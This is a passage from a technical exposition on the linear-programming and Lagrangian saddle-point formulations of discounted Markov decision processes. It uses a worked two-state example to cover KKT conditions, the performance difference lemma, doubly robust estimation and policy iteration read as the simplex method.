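The proofs assume finitely many states, finitely many actions and γ < 1. They need no condition on how the states are connected, the starting distribution or the number of optimal policies. Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, make the same assumptions when they use the two programs to describe a decision-maker who plans with a possibly wrong model of the environment. The decision-maker's policy is then optimal for that model, but the zero gap does not imply that the model is correct. Infinite state spaces and average rewards need extra conditions.

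The gap identity is exact only if d obeys the flow constraints. Algorithms that update d gradually usually violate these constraints a little, and then the sum of d times slack at V* no longer equals the loss of the policy recovered from d. For example, if d(A,stay) = ¼ and d(B,stay) = ¾, the recovered policy is "always stay". Its loss is 0.25, but the sum is only ¼·0.5 = 0.125, because "always stay" spends half of its discounted time in A, while d assigns only a quarter of its weight to A.

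Cheng, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning*, trace the discrepancy to this mismatch between the state frequencies in d and those of the recovered policy. A bound is still available if d gives every state at least its starting mass, (1−γ)·μ0(s). For n states with equal starting probabilities, *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) proves that

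Σ d(s,a)·slack(s,a) ≥ ((1−γ)²/n)·max over s of [V*(s) − V^π(s)],

with slacks taken at V*. In the example the right-hand side is (¼/2)·1 = 0.125, so the bound holds with equality. Cheng and colleagues prove that equality occurs in a whole class of MDPs, so no better analysis could improve the bound in general. With many states the factor 1/n makes it weak: a small sum may hide a large loss in some state.

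### The KKT conditions of an MDP

For the value program, the KKT conditions are statements about behaviour in the MDP.

| KKT condition | Meaning in an MDP | Check for V* = (3, 6) and d* |
|---|---|---|
| V is feasible | Bellman inequality: V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ·E[V(next state)] | slacks 0.5, 0, 0 and 4.5 |
| Multipliers are nonnegative | No pair has a negative frequency | d* = 0, ¼, ¾ and 0 |
| Lagrangian is stationary in V | Flow constraints | A: ¼ = ¼ + ½·0; B: ¾ = ¼ + ½·(¾ + ¼) |
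| Complementary slackness | Only greedy actions have positive frequency | all four products are 0 |

The entries in the last column follow the order (A,stay), (A,move), (B,stay), (B,move).

The flow constraints are the stationarity conditions for V, because the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to V(s) is the starting mass at s plus the discounted inflow minus the mass at s.

For V = V*, the slack of a state-action pair is the loss from taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. Moving once from B loses 4.5, because the best value from B is 6 and moving gives 3/2. By complementary slackness, an optimal d puts no mass on any action with a positive loss. Conversely, a feasible d that puts mass only on greedy actions with respect to V* is optimal, because the gap identity then gives a duality gap of zero.

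According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the KKT conditions for smooth problems are necessary at a local minimum if the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality are linearly independent. In linear programs, they are necessary even without this independence. In a nonconvex problem, a point that satisfies the KKT conditions may be a local maximum.

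Now suppose that some V and d satisfy all the conditions, and take a state s with positive mass. At least one action a has d(s,a) > 0, so its slack is zero and V(s) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(next state)]. By the Bellman inequality, no other action gives a larger right-hand side. Hence

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ·E[V(next state)] },

which is the Bellman optimality equation in state s.

If every state has a positive starting probability, the equation holds at every state. Ying and Zhu prove this by contradiction. If every action in some state s had positive slack, the mass at s would be zero by complementary slackness. But the flow constraint requires that mass to be at least (1−γ)·μ0(s), which is positive.

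The direct proof derives strong duality from the Bellman equation. Conversely, the general theorem guarantees that an optimal pair exists, and the KKT conditions then give a solution of the Bellman equation without any contraction argument.

### Ties and unvisited states

Complementary slackness requires one of d(s,a) and slack(s,a) to be zero, and it allows both to be. This happens when two actions are equally good. Raise the reward for staying in A from 1 to 1.5. Staying in A forever is then worth 3, the same as moving to B, so both actions have zero slack at V* = (3, 6). Each of these occupancies is optimal, with return 2.25:

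- d(A,stay) = ½ and d(B,stay) = ½, from "always stay";
- d(A,move) = ¼ and d(B,stay) = ¾, from "move from A, stay in B";
- any mixture of the two. Equal weights give d(A,stay) = ¼, d(A,move) = ⅛ and d(B,stay) = ⅝, and the recovered policy moves from A with probability ⅓.

Positive slack at V* therefore proves that an action is suboptimal, but a zero in d* does not. Three constraints now hold with equality in two variables, so their gradients are linearly dependent and the multipliers are not unique.

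Chen and Wang (2016) prove in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Methods and Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* that the primal and dual programs each have exactly one solution when the optimal policy is unique and all states have positive weight.

Ties make d* ambiguous but leave V* unique, while states that the process never reaches have the opposite effect. For example, if the process always starts in B, it never reaches A, and every V(A) from 3 to 12 is optimal. The KKT conditions hold for all these value functions because the state-action pairs in A have zero mass, so their slacks may be positive.

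On visited states, however, every optimal V equals V*. Let d be optimal, and let π be the policy recovered from it. The states with positive mass under d form a closed set under π, since any state that π can reach from them receives some inflow. By complementary slackness, V satisfies the linear equations for V^π on this set, so V = V^π there. Since V^π ≤ V* ≤ V for every feasible V, all three are equal on this set.

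Because V can vary in unvisited states, a policy read from V alone can be wrong. With V = (5, 6), staying in A appears to be worth 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and moving appears to be worth 3, so the greedy choice in A is to stay, although moving is better. With V = (12, 6), moving from B has zero slack, because 12/2 = 6. But a policy that moves from B and then stays in A has a return of only 0.5, against the optimal 3. The loss of 2.5 follows from the gap identity, since half of the mass is now on staying in A, where the slack is 12 − 1 − 6 = 5. Zero slack therefore identifies optimal actions only if V equals V* in the states those actions lead to. Zhu and Han, who state that the binding inequalities mark the optimal actions, avoid the problem by giving every state weight 1 in the objective.

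A policy that must work from every state should therefore be greedy with respect to V* everywhere, as the mean field monograph points out.

### The performance difference lemma

The proof of the gap identity never used the Bellman inequality. The identity therefore also holds for functions V that are not feasible, such as the value function of a poor policy. Take V = V^π for some policy π, and let d be the occupancy d^σ of another policy σ. The left-hand side is J(π) − J(σ). The slack of a pair at V^π is minus its advantage, V^π(s) − r(s,a) − γ·E[V^π(next state)]. Changing the signs gives

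J(σ) − J(π) = Σ d^σ(s,a)·[r(s,a) + γ·E[V^π(next state)] − V^π(s)].

This is the performance difference lemma. The return of σ exceeds that of π by the average advantage, measured with π's values, of the actions σ takes in the states it visits. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* by adding and subtracting V^π of the current state at each step of a run of σ. Regrouping the terms turns each reward into an advantage and leaves V^π of the first state. Their formula has an extra factor 1/(1−γ) because their value functions, and hence their advantages, already include the factor 1−γ. Cheng and colleagues replace V^π with an arbitrary function and obtain the lemma as a special case.

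For "always stay", V^π = (2, 6), and moving from A has advantage 1. The best policy moves from A with frequency ¼ and otherwise stays in B, which has advantage 0, so it is better than "always stay" by ¼·1 = 0.25. In the other direction, staying in A has advantage −0.5 with respect to the best policy, and "always stay" does this with frequency ½, which gives a difference of −0.25.

If no action that σ takes has a negative advantage, σ is at least as good as π. Policy iteration relies on this, and the simplex method for linear programs uses the same advantages to choose its next corner.

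The function (2, 6) is infeasible in the value program because moving from A has slack 2 − 3 = −1. Any deterministic policy, paired with its own value function, satisfies the flow constraints and nonnegativity, and it satisfies complementary slackness because its actions have zero advantage. If the policy is suboptimal, its value function violates the Bellman inequality in at least one state.

The policy may never visit that state. Suppose that the process always starts in A, and that the policy stays in A and moves from B. Its values are 2 in A and 1 in B. In A, the only state it visits, moving has advantage ½·1 − 2 = −1.5, so no action there looks better than staying. But staying in B has advantage 3 + ½·1 − 1 = 2.5. The optimal policy moves to B and stays there, so its occupancy is ½ on moving from A and ½ on staying in B. By the lemma, its return is higher by ½·(−1.5) + ½·2.5 = 0.5, which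 matches the difference between its return of 1.5 and the original policy's return of 1.

Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. The lemma weights advantages by the state frequencies of the new policy, which are unknown until someone runs it or computes them. For a small change, the frequencies of the old policy are enough. If a policy follows σ with probability α and π otherwise, its return changes by

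α·Σ_s d^π(s)·Σ_a σ(a|s)·(advantage of a in s) + terms of order α².

In the example with equal starting probabilities, let π be "always stay" and σ the best policy. The formula gives a gain of α/2, but the true gain is α/(2(1+α)). At α = 1 the formula gives 0.5, twice the true gain of 0.25, because a policy that leaves A at once spends half as much discounted time there as π does.

The lemma also bounds how far from optimal a policy can be when its own visits reveal little room for improvement. Suppose that the average over d^π of the largest advantage in each state is at most ε. Then Kakade and Langford's argument gives

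J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε·max over s of [d*(s)/d^π(s)],

where d*(s) and d^π(s) are the masses that the two policies give to state s. When the process always starts in A, the policy in the last example has ε = 0 but never visits B, so the ratio is infinite and the bound is empty. They recommend starting runs from a more evenly spread distribution, which keeps the ratio finite.

### How the optimal return responds to a change in rewards

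The multipliers in the feed problem were prices that gave the extra cost of a slightly larger requirement. In the value program, the right-hand sides of the constraints are the rewards, so the multiplier d*(s,a) is the rate at which the optimal return rises with r(s,a).

The return of a fixed policy is J(π) = Σ d^π(s,a)·r(s,a), and the frequencies d^π do not depend on the rewards. If each r(s,a) changes by Δ(s,a), the return therefore changes by Σ d^π(s,a)·Δ(s,a). Rewards do not appear in the flow constraints either, so the optimal frequencies d* remain feasible after the change. The new optimal return is therefore at least the old one plus Σ d*(s,a)·Δ(s,a), however large the change, with equality as long as d* stays optimal.

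In the example, d*(B,stay) = 0.75. Raising the reward for staying in B from 3 to 3.1 should raise the optimal return by 0.75·0.1 = 0.075. Solving the problem again gives V* = (3.1, 6.2), whose objective is ¼·9.3 = 2.325, as predicted.

A large cut shows where the prediction ends. Let the reward for staying in B be ρ instead of 3.

| Range of ρ | Best policy | Optimal return | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
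| ρ ≥ 2 | move from A, stay in B | ¾·ρ | ¾ |
| ½ ≤ ρ ≤ 2 | always stay | ½ + ½·ρ | ½ |
| ρ ≤ ½ | stay in A, move from B | ¾ | 0 |

The slope in each range is the frequency with which the best policy stays in B. At ρ = 2 two policies are tied, so d* is not unique and the slope jumps from ½ to ¾. Cutting the reward from 3 to 1 lowers the return to 1, rather than to the 0.75 obtained by extrapolating with slope ¾, because the best policy changes. The optimal return is always a convex function of the rewards, since it is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, one per deterministic policy.

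An action that the best policy does not use has d* = 0, so a small increase in its reward does not change the optimal return. The largest increase with no effect is the slack at V*. If r(s,a) rises by no more than slack(s,a), V* stays feasible and complementary slackness still holds, so both V* and d* stay optimal. Staying in A becomes as good as moving when its reward has risen by 0.5, to 1.5. Beyond that, the return grows by ½ for each further unit of reward. Moving from B would need a reward of 4.5 to be as good as staying.

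The value function has a similar interpretation, because V is the multiplier on the flow constraints and the starting distribution appears on their right-hand side. Moving 0.1 of the starting probability from A to B raises the optimal return by (1−γ)·0.1·(6 − 3) = 0.15, to 2.4. Since V* does not depend on μ0, the same formula holds for changes of any size.

Transition probabilities multiply V in the constraints, so the effect of changing them depends on both V* and d*. When V* and d* are unique, the rate of change of the optimal return with respect to P(s'|s,a) is the derivative of the Lagrangian, γ·d*(s,a)·V*(s'). Suppose that moving from A fails one time in ten and leaves the process in A with no reward. The predicted change in return is ½·¼·0.1·(3 − 6) = −0.0375. The exact return is about 2.2105, a fall of 0.0395. The actual fall is slightly larger than predicted because V*(A) also falls,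 from 3 to about 2.84.

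## How do the two linear programs become one game between value and policy?

The Lagrangian, whose derivative gave the effect of changing a transition probability, contains both linear programs. Moving the constraints of the value program into its objective, with multipliers d(s,a) ≥ 0, gives

L(V,d) = (1−γ)·μ0·V + Σ d(s,a)·[r(s,a) + γ·E[V(next state)] − V(s)].

The bracket is minus the slack, so it is positive where V violates the Bellman inequality. In the two-state example,

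L(V,d) = ¼·V(A) + ¼·V(B) + d(A,stay)·[1 − ½·V(A)] + d(A,move)·[½·V(B) − V(A)] + d(B,stay)·[3 − ½·V(B)] + d(B,move)·[½·V(A) − V(B)].

### From constraints to penalties

Fix V and maximise L over d ≥ 0. If V = (2, 6), moving from A violates its inequality by 1, so a weight of k on that pair and zero elsewhere gives L = 2 + k, which grows without limit. If V satisfies every inequality, no bracket is positive, so the best choice is d = 0, or any weight on pairs with zero slack. Hence

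max over d ≥ 0 of L(V,d) = (1−γ)·μ0·V if V is feasible, and +∞ otherwise.

Minimising this over all V, with no constraints, therefore gives the same answer as the value program. Nachum and Dai derive the same conversion for any convex objective with linear constraints. They start with an indicator function, which is 0 where the constraints hold and infinite elsewhere, and rewrite it as a maximum over multipliers.

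Now fix d and minimise over V. Collecting the terms that contain each V(s) gives

L(V,d) = Σ d(s,a)·r(s,a) + Σ_s V(s)·[(1−γ)·μ0(s) + γ·Σ P(s|s',a')·d(s',a') − Σ_a d(s,a)].

This bracket is the flow error at s, the amount by which d breaks the flow constraint there. For example, if d(A,stay) = ¼ and d(B,stay) = ¾, the flow errors are ⅛ at A and −⅛ at B, so L = 2.5 + (V(A) − V(B))/8. Lowering V(A) or raising V(B) then makes L fall without limit. If every flow constraint holds, L does not depend on V and equals the expected reward Σ d·r. Minimising L over V and then maximising the result over d is therefore the same as solving the occupancy program.

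Since the two programs have the same optimal value,

min over V of max over d ≥ 0 of L(V,d) = max over d ≥ 0 of min over V of L(V,d),

and both sides are 2.25 in the example.

The x-player and the λ-player of the general game are now a V-player and a d-player. The V-player wants low values, but wherever they are too low to satisfy a Bellman inequality, the d-player can raise L by putting weight on the corresponding state-action pair. Dai and colleagues describe the contest this way. The V-player also restrains the d-player. The d-player wants to put all its weight on staying in B, which has a reward of 3, but then L = 3 + ¼·V(A) − ¼·V(B), and the V-player can raise V(B) until the d-player does better by moving some weight elsewhere.

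Neither player can gain by deviating from V* and d*. Substituting V* = (3, 6) gives

L(V*,d) = 2.25 − 0.5·d(A,stay) − 4.5·d(B,move),

which no d ≥ 0 can push above 2.25, and L(V,d*) = 2.25 for every V.

### Keeping both players within bounds

Before an algorithm converges, its V usually violates some inequality slightly, and its d violates some flow constraint slightly. If the domains of V and d were unbounded, each player's best reply would then be infinite, however close the pair was to the solution, so the size of these replies could not be used to measure progress. Unbounded domains also allow arbitrarily large gradients.

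Algorithms therefore restrict both players to bounded sets. If rewards lie between 0 and R, V* lies in the box 0 ≤ V(s) ≤ R/(1−γ) (0 to 6 in the example). The entries of d* are nonnegative and sum to 1, so d* lies in the probability simplex. The saddle-point inequalities hold for every V and every d ≥ 0, so they still hold on these smaller sets, and the value of the game stays the same.

With d restricted to the simplex, the penalties are finite but still large enough that the V-player gains nothing by violating a constraint. The d-player's best reply is to put all its weight on the pair with the largest violation, so a largest violation of v adds v to L. Adding a constant c to every V(s) raises every slack by (1−γ)·c, so the V-player could instead remove the violation by raising V by v/(1−γ) everywhere. This would also add exactly v to the objective. For V = (2, 6), the objective is 2 and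 the largest violation is 1, so the penalised value is 2 + 1 = 3. Raising V by 2 everywhere gives the feasible (4, 8), whose objective is also 3.

When d sums to 1, however, adding a constant to V does not change L, so V is determined only up to a constant. In the bounded game, (2, 5) is as good as (3, 6), because its objective of 1.75 and its largest violation of 0.5 add up to 2.25, the same total as for (3, 6). Both give the same greedy actions, but (2, 5) understates what the best policy earns. Chen and Wang call their bounded problem equivalent to the original, which is true of the optimal value and the greedy actions but not of the level of V.

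Chen and Wang also require d to give each state at least its starting mass, which the flow constraints guarantee for d*. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* uses a similar minimum. When d breaks the flow constraints, the earlier bound on a policy's loss depends on such a minimum.

The box can also be too tight. Because V*(B) = 6 is on its edge, a V-player at V* cannot raise V(B) to lower L when d has too much mass in B. *Efficiently Solving MDPs with Stochastic Mirror Descent* (Jin and Sidford, 2020) uses a box from −2M to 2M, where M bounds the true values. From V*, every coordinate can move by at least M in either direction, so the V-player can lower L by at least M times the sum of the absolute flow errors. If a pair is nearly a saddle point, this possible reduction is small, so the flow errors are small too. Jin and Sidford use this to turn an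 approximate saddle point into a near-optimal policy. For the d with flow errors of ⅛ and −⅛, the V-player can lower L to 1.75 in the tight box and to −0.5 in the larger one.

### Gradients that samples can estimate

The derivative of L with respect to V(s) is the flow error at s, and the derivative with respect to d(s,a) is minus the slack at (s,a). Computing either derivative exactly requires the transition probabilities, but both are averages over random transitions.

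The gradient with respect to V can be estimated by drawing a starting state s₀ from μ0, a pair (s,a) from d, and a next state s' from P. Each draw gives a vector with 1−γ added at s₀, γ added at s' and 1 subtracted at s, and the average of these vectors is the gradient. With d(A,stay) = ¼ and d(B,stay) = ¾ as before, drawing s₀ = A and the pair (B,stay) gives (½, −½). The average over all draws is (⅛, −⅛), the flow errors at A and B.

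For d, one transition from (s,a) gives the number

r(s,a) + γ·V(s') − V(s),

known as the temporal difference, and its average over s' is the derivative. To estimate the whole gradient, Jin and Sidford pick one of the N state-action pairs uniformly at random and multiply its temporal difference by N. Chen and Wang change only two entries of V and one entry of d after each observed transition, before moving d back into its allowed set.

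This works because L is linear in the transition probabilities. The Bellman optimality equation takes a maximum after averaging, so replacing the averages with samples gives a biased estimate. Suppose that each of two actions leads to a value of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both actions are worth 1, but if we sample each one independently, the larger of the two values is 1.5 on average.

The sampling distribution affects the noise. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* draws actions from the current policy to concentrate samples on promising actions, and corrects for this by dividing by the probability of each draw. As the policy becomes nearly deterministic, some of these probabilities approach zero and the variance has no upper bound, so the standard convergence proofs do not apply.

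A learner with only recorded data cannot draw pairs from d at all. Let D(s,a) be the frequency of each pair in the data, and write d(s,a) = w(s,a)·D(s,a). Then

L = (1−γ)·E[V(s₀)] + E[w(s,a)·(r(s,a) + γ·V(s') − V(s))],

where the second average runs over the recorded transitions. Nachum and Dai use this change of variables, which requires the data to include every pair that d uses. If a pair with positive d never occurs in the data, no finite w can represent it.

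### Why half of a solution is not enough

L(V, d*) is 2.25 for every V, so minimising it over V does not identify V*. The vectors (0, 0) and (100, −50) are also minimisers. A policy that is greedy with respect to (0, 0) takes the larger immediate reward, so it stays in both states and earns 2.

Knowing V* and then maximising over d is not much better. By the formula for L(V*,d), any d in the simplex with no weight on staying in A or moving from B attains the maximum, whether or not it obeys the flow constraints. Such a d may put all its weight on staying in B, in which case it does not determine the action in A. Choosing between the actions in A with equal probability then gives a return of about 2.17, although the best policy is unique.

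At a saddle point, each player's choice is a best reply to the other's. If d* is paired with V = (0, 0), the d-player can raise L from 2.25 to 3 by moving all its weight to staying in B. If V* is paired with all the weight on staying in B, the V-player can lower L from 2.25 to 1.5 by lowering V(A) to 0. Neither pair is a saddle point, even though each contains one optimal choice.

This safeguard depends on the V-player having enough choices. Practical algorithms often limit V to a family of functions, such as those a particular neural network can represent. Such a family can be too small even if it contains V*. If it contains only V*, for example, the V-player cannot make the reply that exposed the bad d, and the pair becomes a saddle point of the restricted game.

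### A doubly robust estimate of return

The same indifference is useful when the goal is to estimate the return of a given policy π. Any d^π obeys the flow constraints, so L(V,d^π) = J(π) for every V. Now keep π fixed and let the weights vary only over states, so that d(s,a) = ρ(s)·π(a|s). Write r^π(s) for the average reward of π's actions in s. The Lagrangian becomes

L_π(V,ρ) = (1−γ)·μ0·V + Σ ρ(s)·[r^π(s) + γ·E[V(next state)] − V(s)],

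where π chooses the action that leads to the next state. If ρ is the true state frequency d^π(s), this equals J(π) whatever V is. If V = V^π, every bracket is zero and it equals J(π) whatever ρ is. An estimate that is right when either of its two ingredients is right is called doubly robust. Subtracting L_π(V,d^π) from L_π(V,ρ) gives the exact error:

L_π(V,ρ) − J(π) = Σ_s [d^π(s) − ρ(s)]·[V(s) − r^π(s) − γ·E[V(next state)]].

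Each term is a product of two errors, so two small errors produce a much smaller one. The policy "always stay" has return 2, state frequencies (½, ½) and values (2, 6). If the estimates are ρ = (0.6, 0.4) and V = (2, 5), using V alone gives ¼·7 = 1.75, and using ρ alone gives 0.6·1 + 0.4·3 = 1.8. The Lagrangian gives 1.75 + 0.4·0.5 = 1.95, which is closer to the true return than either.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation*, derived this formula as a statistical estimator. They added the estimate based on V to the one based on ρ, subtracted a third estimate that contains the errors of both, and proved that the result is the Lagrangian. Their guarantee covers bias but not variance, which can be larger than that of the estimate based on ρ and, if the two sets of samples are independent, is never smaller than that of the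 estimate based on V. When the estimates of V and ρ are both poor, the product of their errors may also be large.

*Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (2021) uses the property to derive upper and lower bounds on J(π), with functions of states and actions instead of V. In terms of V, if a set of functions contains V^π, then for any ρ the smallest and largest values of L_π over the set enclose J(π), because L_π equals J(π) at V^π. For example, with ρ = (0.6, 0.4) and V(A) and V(B) each between 0 and 6, L_π = 1.8 − 0.05·V(A) + 0.05·V(B) ranges from 1.5 to 2.1, which includes the true return of 2.

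Double robustness holds only partly for the best return. An exact d* gives 2.25 for every V. With V*, the estimate is 2.25 if d puts no weight on actions with positive slack, and too low otherwise.

### Making the policy a variable

So far the policy has been hidden inside d. Dai and colleagues make it explicit by writing d(s,a) = α(s)·π(a|s), where α is a probability distribution over states:

L(V,α,π) = (1−γ)·μ0·V + Σ_s α(s)·Σ_a π(a|s)·[r(s,a) + γ·E[V(next state)] − V(s)].

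Every α and π give a d in the simplex, and every d in the simplex splits into an α and a π in this way. The maximum over α and π of the minimum over V is therefore still 2.25. An algorithm can now update the policy directly, as actor-critic methods do.

The drawback is that L is no longer jointly concave in the maximising variables α and π. It is linear in each when the other is fixed, but it contains their product. Take V = (2, 6), let the policy stay in B, and let p be the probability of moving from A. Then L = 2 + α(A)·p. At α(A) = p = 0 it is 2, and at α(A) = p = 1 it is 3, but halfway between them it is 2.25, below the average of 2.5. At α(A) = p = 0 both derivatives are zero, so a gradient method that starts there stays there, although L could rise to 3. The floor on state weights prevents this, because with α(A) ≥ ¼ the derivative with respect to p is at least ¼. When V, α and π are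 tables with one entry per state or pair, the problem is convex-concave only if one treats the product d as the variable, although Dai and colleagues call it convex-concave.

An explicit policy helps most when an algorithm learns from recorded data. The algorithm learns the weights w, but recovering the policy from d = w·D also requires the data frequencies D, which are usually unknown. A common substitute is to fit a policy that imitates the recorded actions, weighted by w. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, construct a two-state, two-action MDP where this fails. Even with weights that would yield an optimal policy if D were known, imitation from a finite sample returns a suboptimal policy with a probability that does not shrink as the sample grows.

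Their alternative gives the constraint a second copy of d, from which the policy is read, and a multiplier Q(s,a) that keeps the copies equal. After simplification, the Lagrangian is

L(d,π,Q) = (1−γ)·E[Q(s₀,a₀)] + Σ d(s,a)·[r(s,a) + γ·E[Q(s',a')] − Q(s,a)],

where π chooses a₀ and a'. This is the Lagrangian of the program for evaluating one policy, with the policy now a variable. On eight simulated control tasks with safety limits, Ko and colleagues compared their algorithm with a variant that recovers the policy from weights. The explicit policy earned more on five tasks and less on three. It kept its average cost within the limit on all eight, and the variant exceeded the limit on five.

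Ko and colleagues also show that restricted function families can produce false saddle points here. In their example, which has limits on additional rewards, the families contain an optimal policy, its occupancy measure and the optimal Q functions for all the relevant combinations of rewards. Even so, one saddle point has a suboptimal policy.

The remedy is a family that contains the action values Q^π of every candidate policy π, and not only of the best. Without the extra limits, double robustness explains why this works. Let (d̂, π̂, Q̂) be a saddle point of the restricted game, and suppose that π* and d* are among the maximising player's choices. Then

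J(π*) = L(d*,π*,Q̂) ≤ L(d̂,π̂,Q̂) ≤ L(d̂,π̂,Q^π̂) = J(π̂).

The left equality holds because d* is exact, and the right one because Q^π̂ is exact for π̂. The inequalities mean that neither player can gain by deviating, so π̂ is optimal. With the extra limits, the family must also contain certain combinations of action values, and some policy must satisfy the limits strictly. Ko and colleagues describe the requirement on the family as strong, though standard in analyses of this kind, and leave open whether a weaker one would be enough for iterative methods.

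## What does policy iteration do, seen as a method for linear programs?

All the KKT conditions of the MDP hold at a saddle point. Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, works towards such a point through a sequence of improving policies. Each policy satisfies every condition except the Bellman inequality, and the method stops when that holds too.

### Evaluate, then switch

Each round of policy iteration starts with an evaluation step, which solves the linear equations for V^π and computes the advantage of every action. The improvement step then switches to the action with the largest advantage in every state where some action has a positive advantage. If no advantage is positive, the current policy is optimal.

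Starting from "stay in A, move from B", the two-state example takes three rounds.

| Policy | V^π(A) | V^π(B) | J(π) | Advantages of the unused actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay in A, move from B | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | move from A: −1.5; stay in B: 2.5 |
| always stay | 2 | 6 | 2 | move from A: 1; move from B: −5 |
| move from A, stay in B | 3 | 6 | 2.25 | stay in A: −0.5; move from B: −4.5 |

By the performance difference lemma, the gain from each switch is the new action's advantage times the frequency with which the new policy takes that action. "Always stay" stays in B for half of its discounted time, so the first switch adds ½·2.5 = 1.25. The second switch adds ¼·1 = 0.25.

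### From corner to corner

Dantzig's simplex method solves a linear program by moving along the edges of the feasible region, from one corner to a neighbouring corner with a better objective value. If every starting probability is positive, then at each corner of the occupancy program exactly one action per state has positive d, and all other entries are zero. To choose which of the zero entries to raise, the simplex method rewrites the objective in terms of the zero entries alone. Their coefficients are called reduced costs.

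For an MDP the rewriting is already done. Taking V = V^π in the gap identity gives, for every d that obeys the flow constraints,

Σ d(s,a)·r(s,a) = J(π) + Σ d(s,a)·(advantage of a in s under π).

The policy's own actions have advantage zero, so only the unused actions remain in the sum, and their reduced costs are their advantages. At the first policy in the table, the objective is

0.75 − 1.5·d(A,move) + 2.5·d(B,stay),

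and at "always stay" it is 2 + d(A,move) − 5·d(B,move), the formula that eliminating variables from the flow constraints gave earlier. Textbooks that minimise use the opposite sign, so their reduced costs are the slacks at V^π, and they raise the variable with the most negative one. Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, write the program as a maximisation and call the advantages gains.

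Suppose the simplex method raises d(B,stay) from 0 to w. The flow constraints then change the other two positive entries to d(B,move) = ¼ − w/2 and d(A,stay) = ¾ − w/2. d(B,move) reaches zero first, at w = ½, when d(A,stay) is still ½. This is the next corner, and it corresponds to the policy "always stay". The entry that falls to zero is always the old action in the same state, because every state must keep at least one positive entry. Each simplex step therefore switches the action in one state, and Post and Ye describe the simplex method on an MDP as a single-switch version of policy iteration.

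Policy iteration switches actions in every state where some action has a positive advantage, so it can move between corners of the feasible set that no edge connects. By the performance difference lemma, this move cannot lower the return.

But switching more actions at once is not always faster. Under "move in both states" every value is 0, so staying in A has advantage 1 and staying in B has advantage 3. Policy iteration switches both actions, which gives "always stay" with a return of 2, and then needs another round to correct the action in A. Switching only the action in B, where the advantage is larger, gives the best policy in one step, with a gain of ¾·3 = 2.25.

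If some states have starting probability zero, a simplex step may change the policy without changing the corner. In the earlier example where the process always starts in A, switching from moving to staying in B leaves the return unchanged, because neither policy visits B. But the switch raises V^π(B) from 1 to 6, which gives moving from A a positive advantage, and the next switch reaches the best policy. Post and Ye avoid such steps by starting one unit of mass in every state, so every action in use has a frequency of at least 1 in their units.

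### Three conditions hold from the start

Any deterministic policy's value function V^π and occupancy d^π satisfy the flow constraints, nonnegativity and complementary slackness. By the gap identity, the two programs' objectives are equal at this pair, even if the policy is poor. For the policy "stay in A, move from B", both objectives are 0.75. But V^π violates the Bellman inequality for staying in B, because V^π(B) is 1 and 3 + ½·V^π(B) is 3.5. The difference of 2.5 is the advantage of staying in B.

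Policy iteration stops when no advantage is positive, because V^π then satisfies every Bellman inequality, so V^π and d^π satisfy all the KKT conditions and are optimal. Checking actions that deviate from π for a single step is therefore enough to show that no other policy is better, even one that differs from π in every state.

It also explains why each round improves the value of every state and not just the average over μ0. Let π' be the new policy and let u = V^π' − V^π. Subtracting the linear equations for the two value functions gives, for each state s,

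u(s) = (advantage under π of the action that π' takes in s) + γ·E[u(next state)],

where π' chooses the action that leads to the next state. So u is the value function of π' in an MDP whose rewards are the old advantages. None of these is negative for the actions that π' takes, so u cannot be negative anywhere. In the example u is (0, 5) after the first switch and (1, 0) after the second. Every round before the last raises at least one value and lowers none, so no policy can return, and the method ends after finitely many rounds. The argument needs exact advantages, which actor-critic methods replace with estimates from samples.

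### Newton's method on the Bellman equation

Newton's method solves an equation F(V) = 0 by replacing F with its linear approximation at the current point and moving to the zero of that approximation. Here F(V) = TV − V, where T is the Bellman operator. Let π' be greedy with respect to the current V. Near V, the maximum in T selects the actions of π', so F is itself linear there, with

F(V)(s) = r(s,π'(s)) + γ·E[V(next state)] − V(s).

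The zero of this linear function is V^π', so one Newton step from V^π is one round of policy iteration. At V = (2, 1), the greedy action in B is to stay, and solving 3 + ½·V(B) − V(B) = 0 gives V(B) = 6. Value iteration, which replaces V with TV, moves V(B) only to 3.5 from there.

If two actions tie, F has a kink and no derivative, but Newton's step with either action still gives the value function of a greedy policy. T takes a maximum, so for every V it is at least as large as each of its linear pieces. The piece for π' maps V^π' to itself, so TV^π' ≥ V^π'. The new values are therefore again too low or exactly right, so the Bellman inequality keeps failing until the last round.

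For smooth equations, Newton's method converges very quickly once it is close to the solution. Here the function F consists of flat pieces, one for each deterministic policy that can be greedy, so the method finds the exact solution once it reaches the right piece. This does not bound the number of pieces it crosses on the way.

### Keeping the Bellman inequality instead

The opposite approach keeps V feasible for the value program throughout and works towards an occupancy that fits it. This is the primal-dual method for linear programs, which also yields Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths and the Hungarian algorithm for matching workers to jobs. *An Analysis of Primal-Dual Algorithms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Cogill, 2016) examines what the method yields for MDPs. The paper minimises costs, so V starts low and rises, whereas with rewards V starts high and falls.

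The method starts with a feasible V and finds the tight state-action pairs, which are those with zero slack. If every state has a tight pair, a policy that takes only tight actions satisfies complementary slackness, so V is optimal. Otherwise, the method finds a direction that decreases V without violating any tight constraint, and moves V in that direction until another constraint becomes tight. The direction comes from solving a smaller linear program, and any direction that improves V is enough, even if it isn't the best one.

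Cogill shows that several familiar algorithms follow from simple choices of direction. Lowering the value of one state at a time, as far as its constraints allow, gives a variant of value iteration named after Gauss, Seidel and Jacobi. A shorter step in the same direction gives Gauss-Seidel value iteration. Lowering the values of all states at once by V − TV gives ordinary value iteration.

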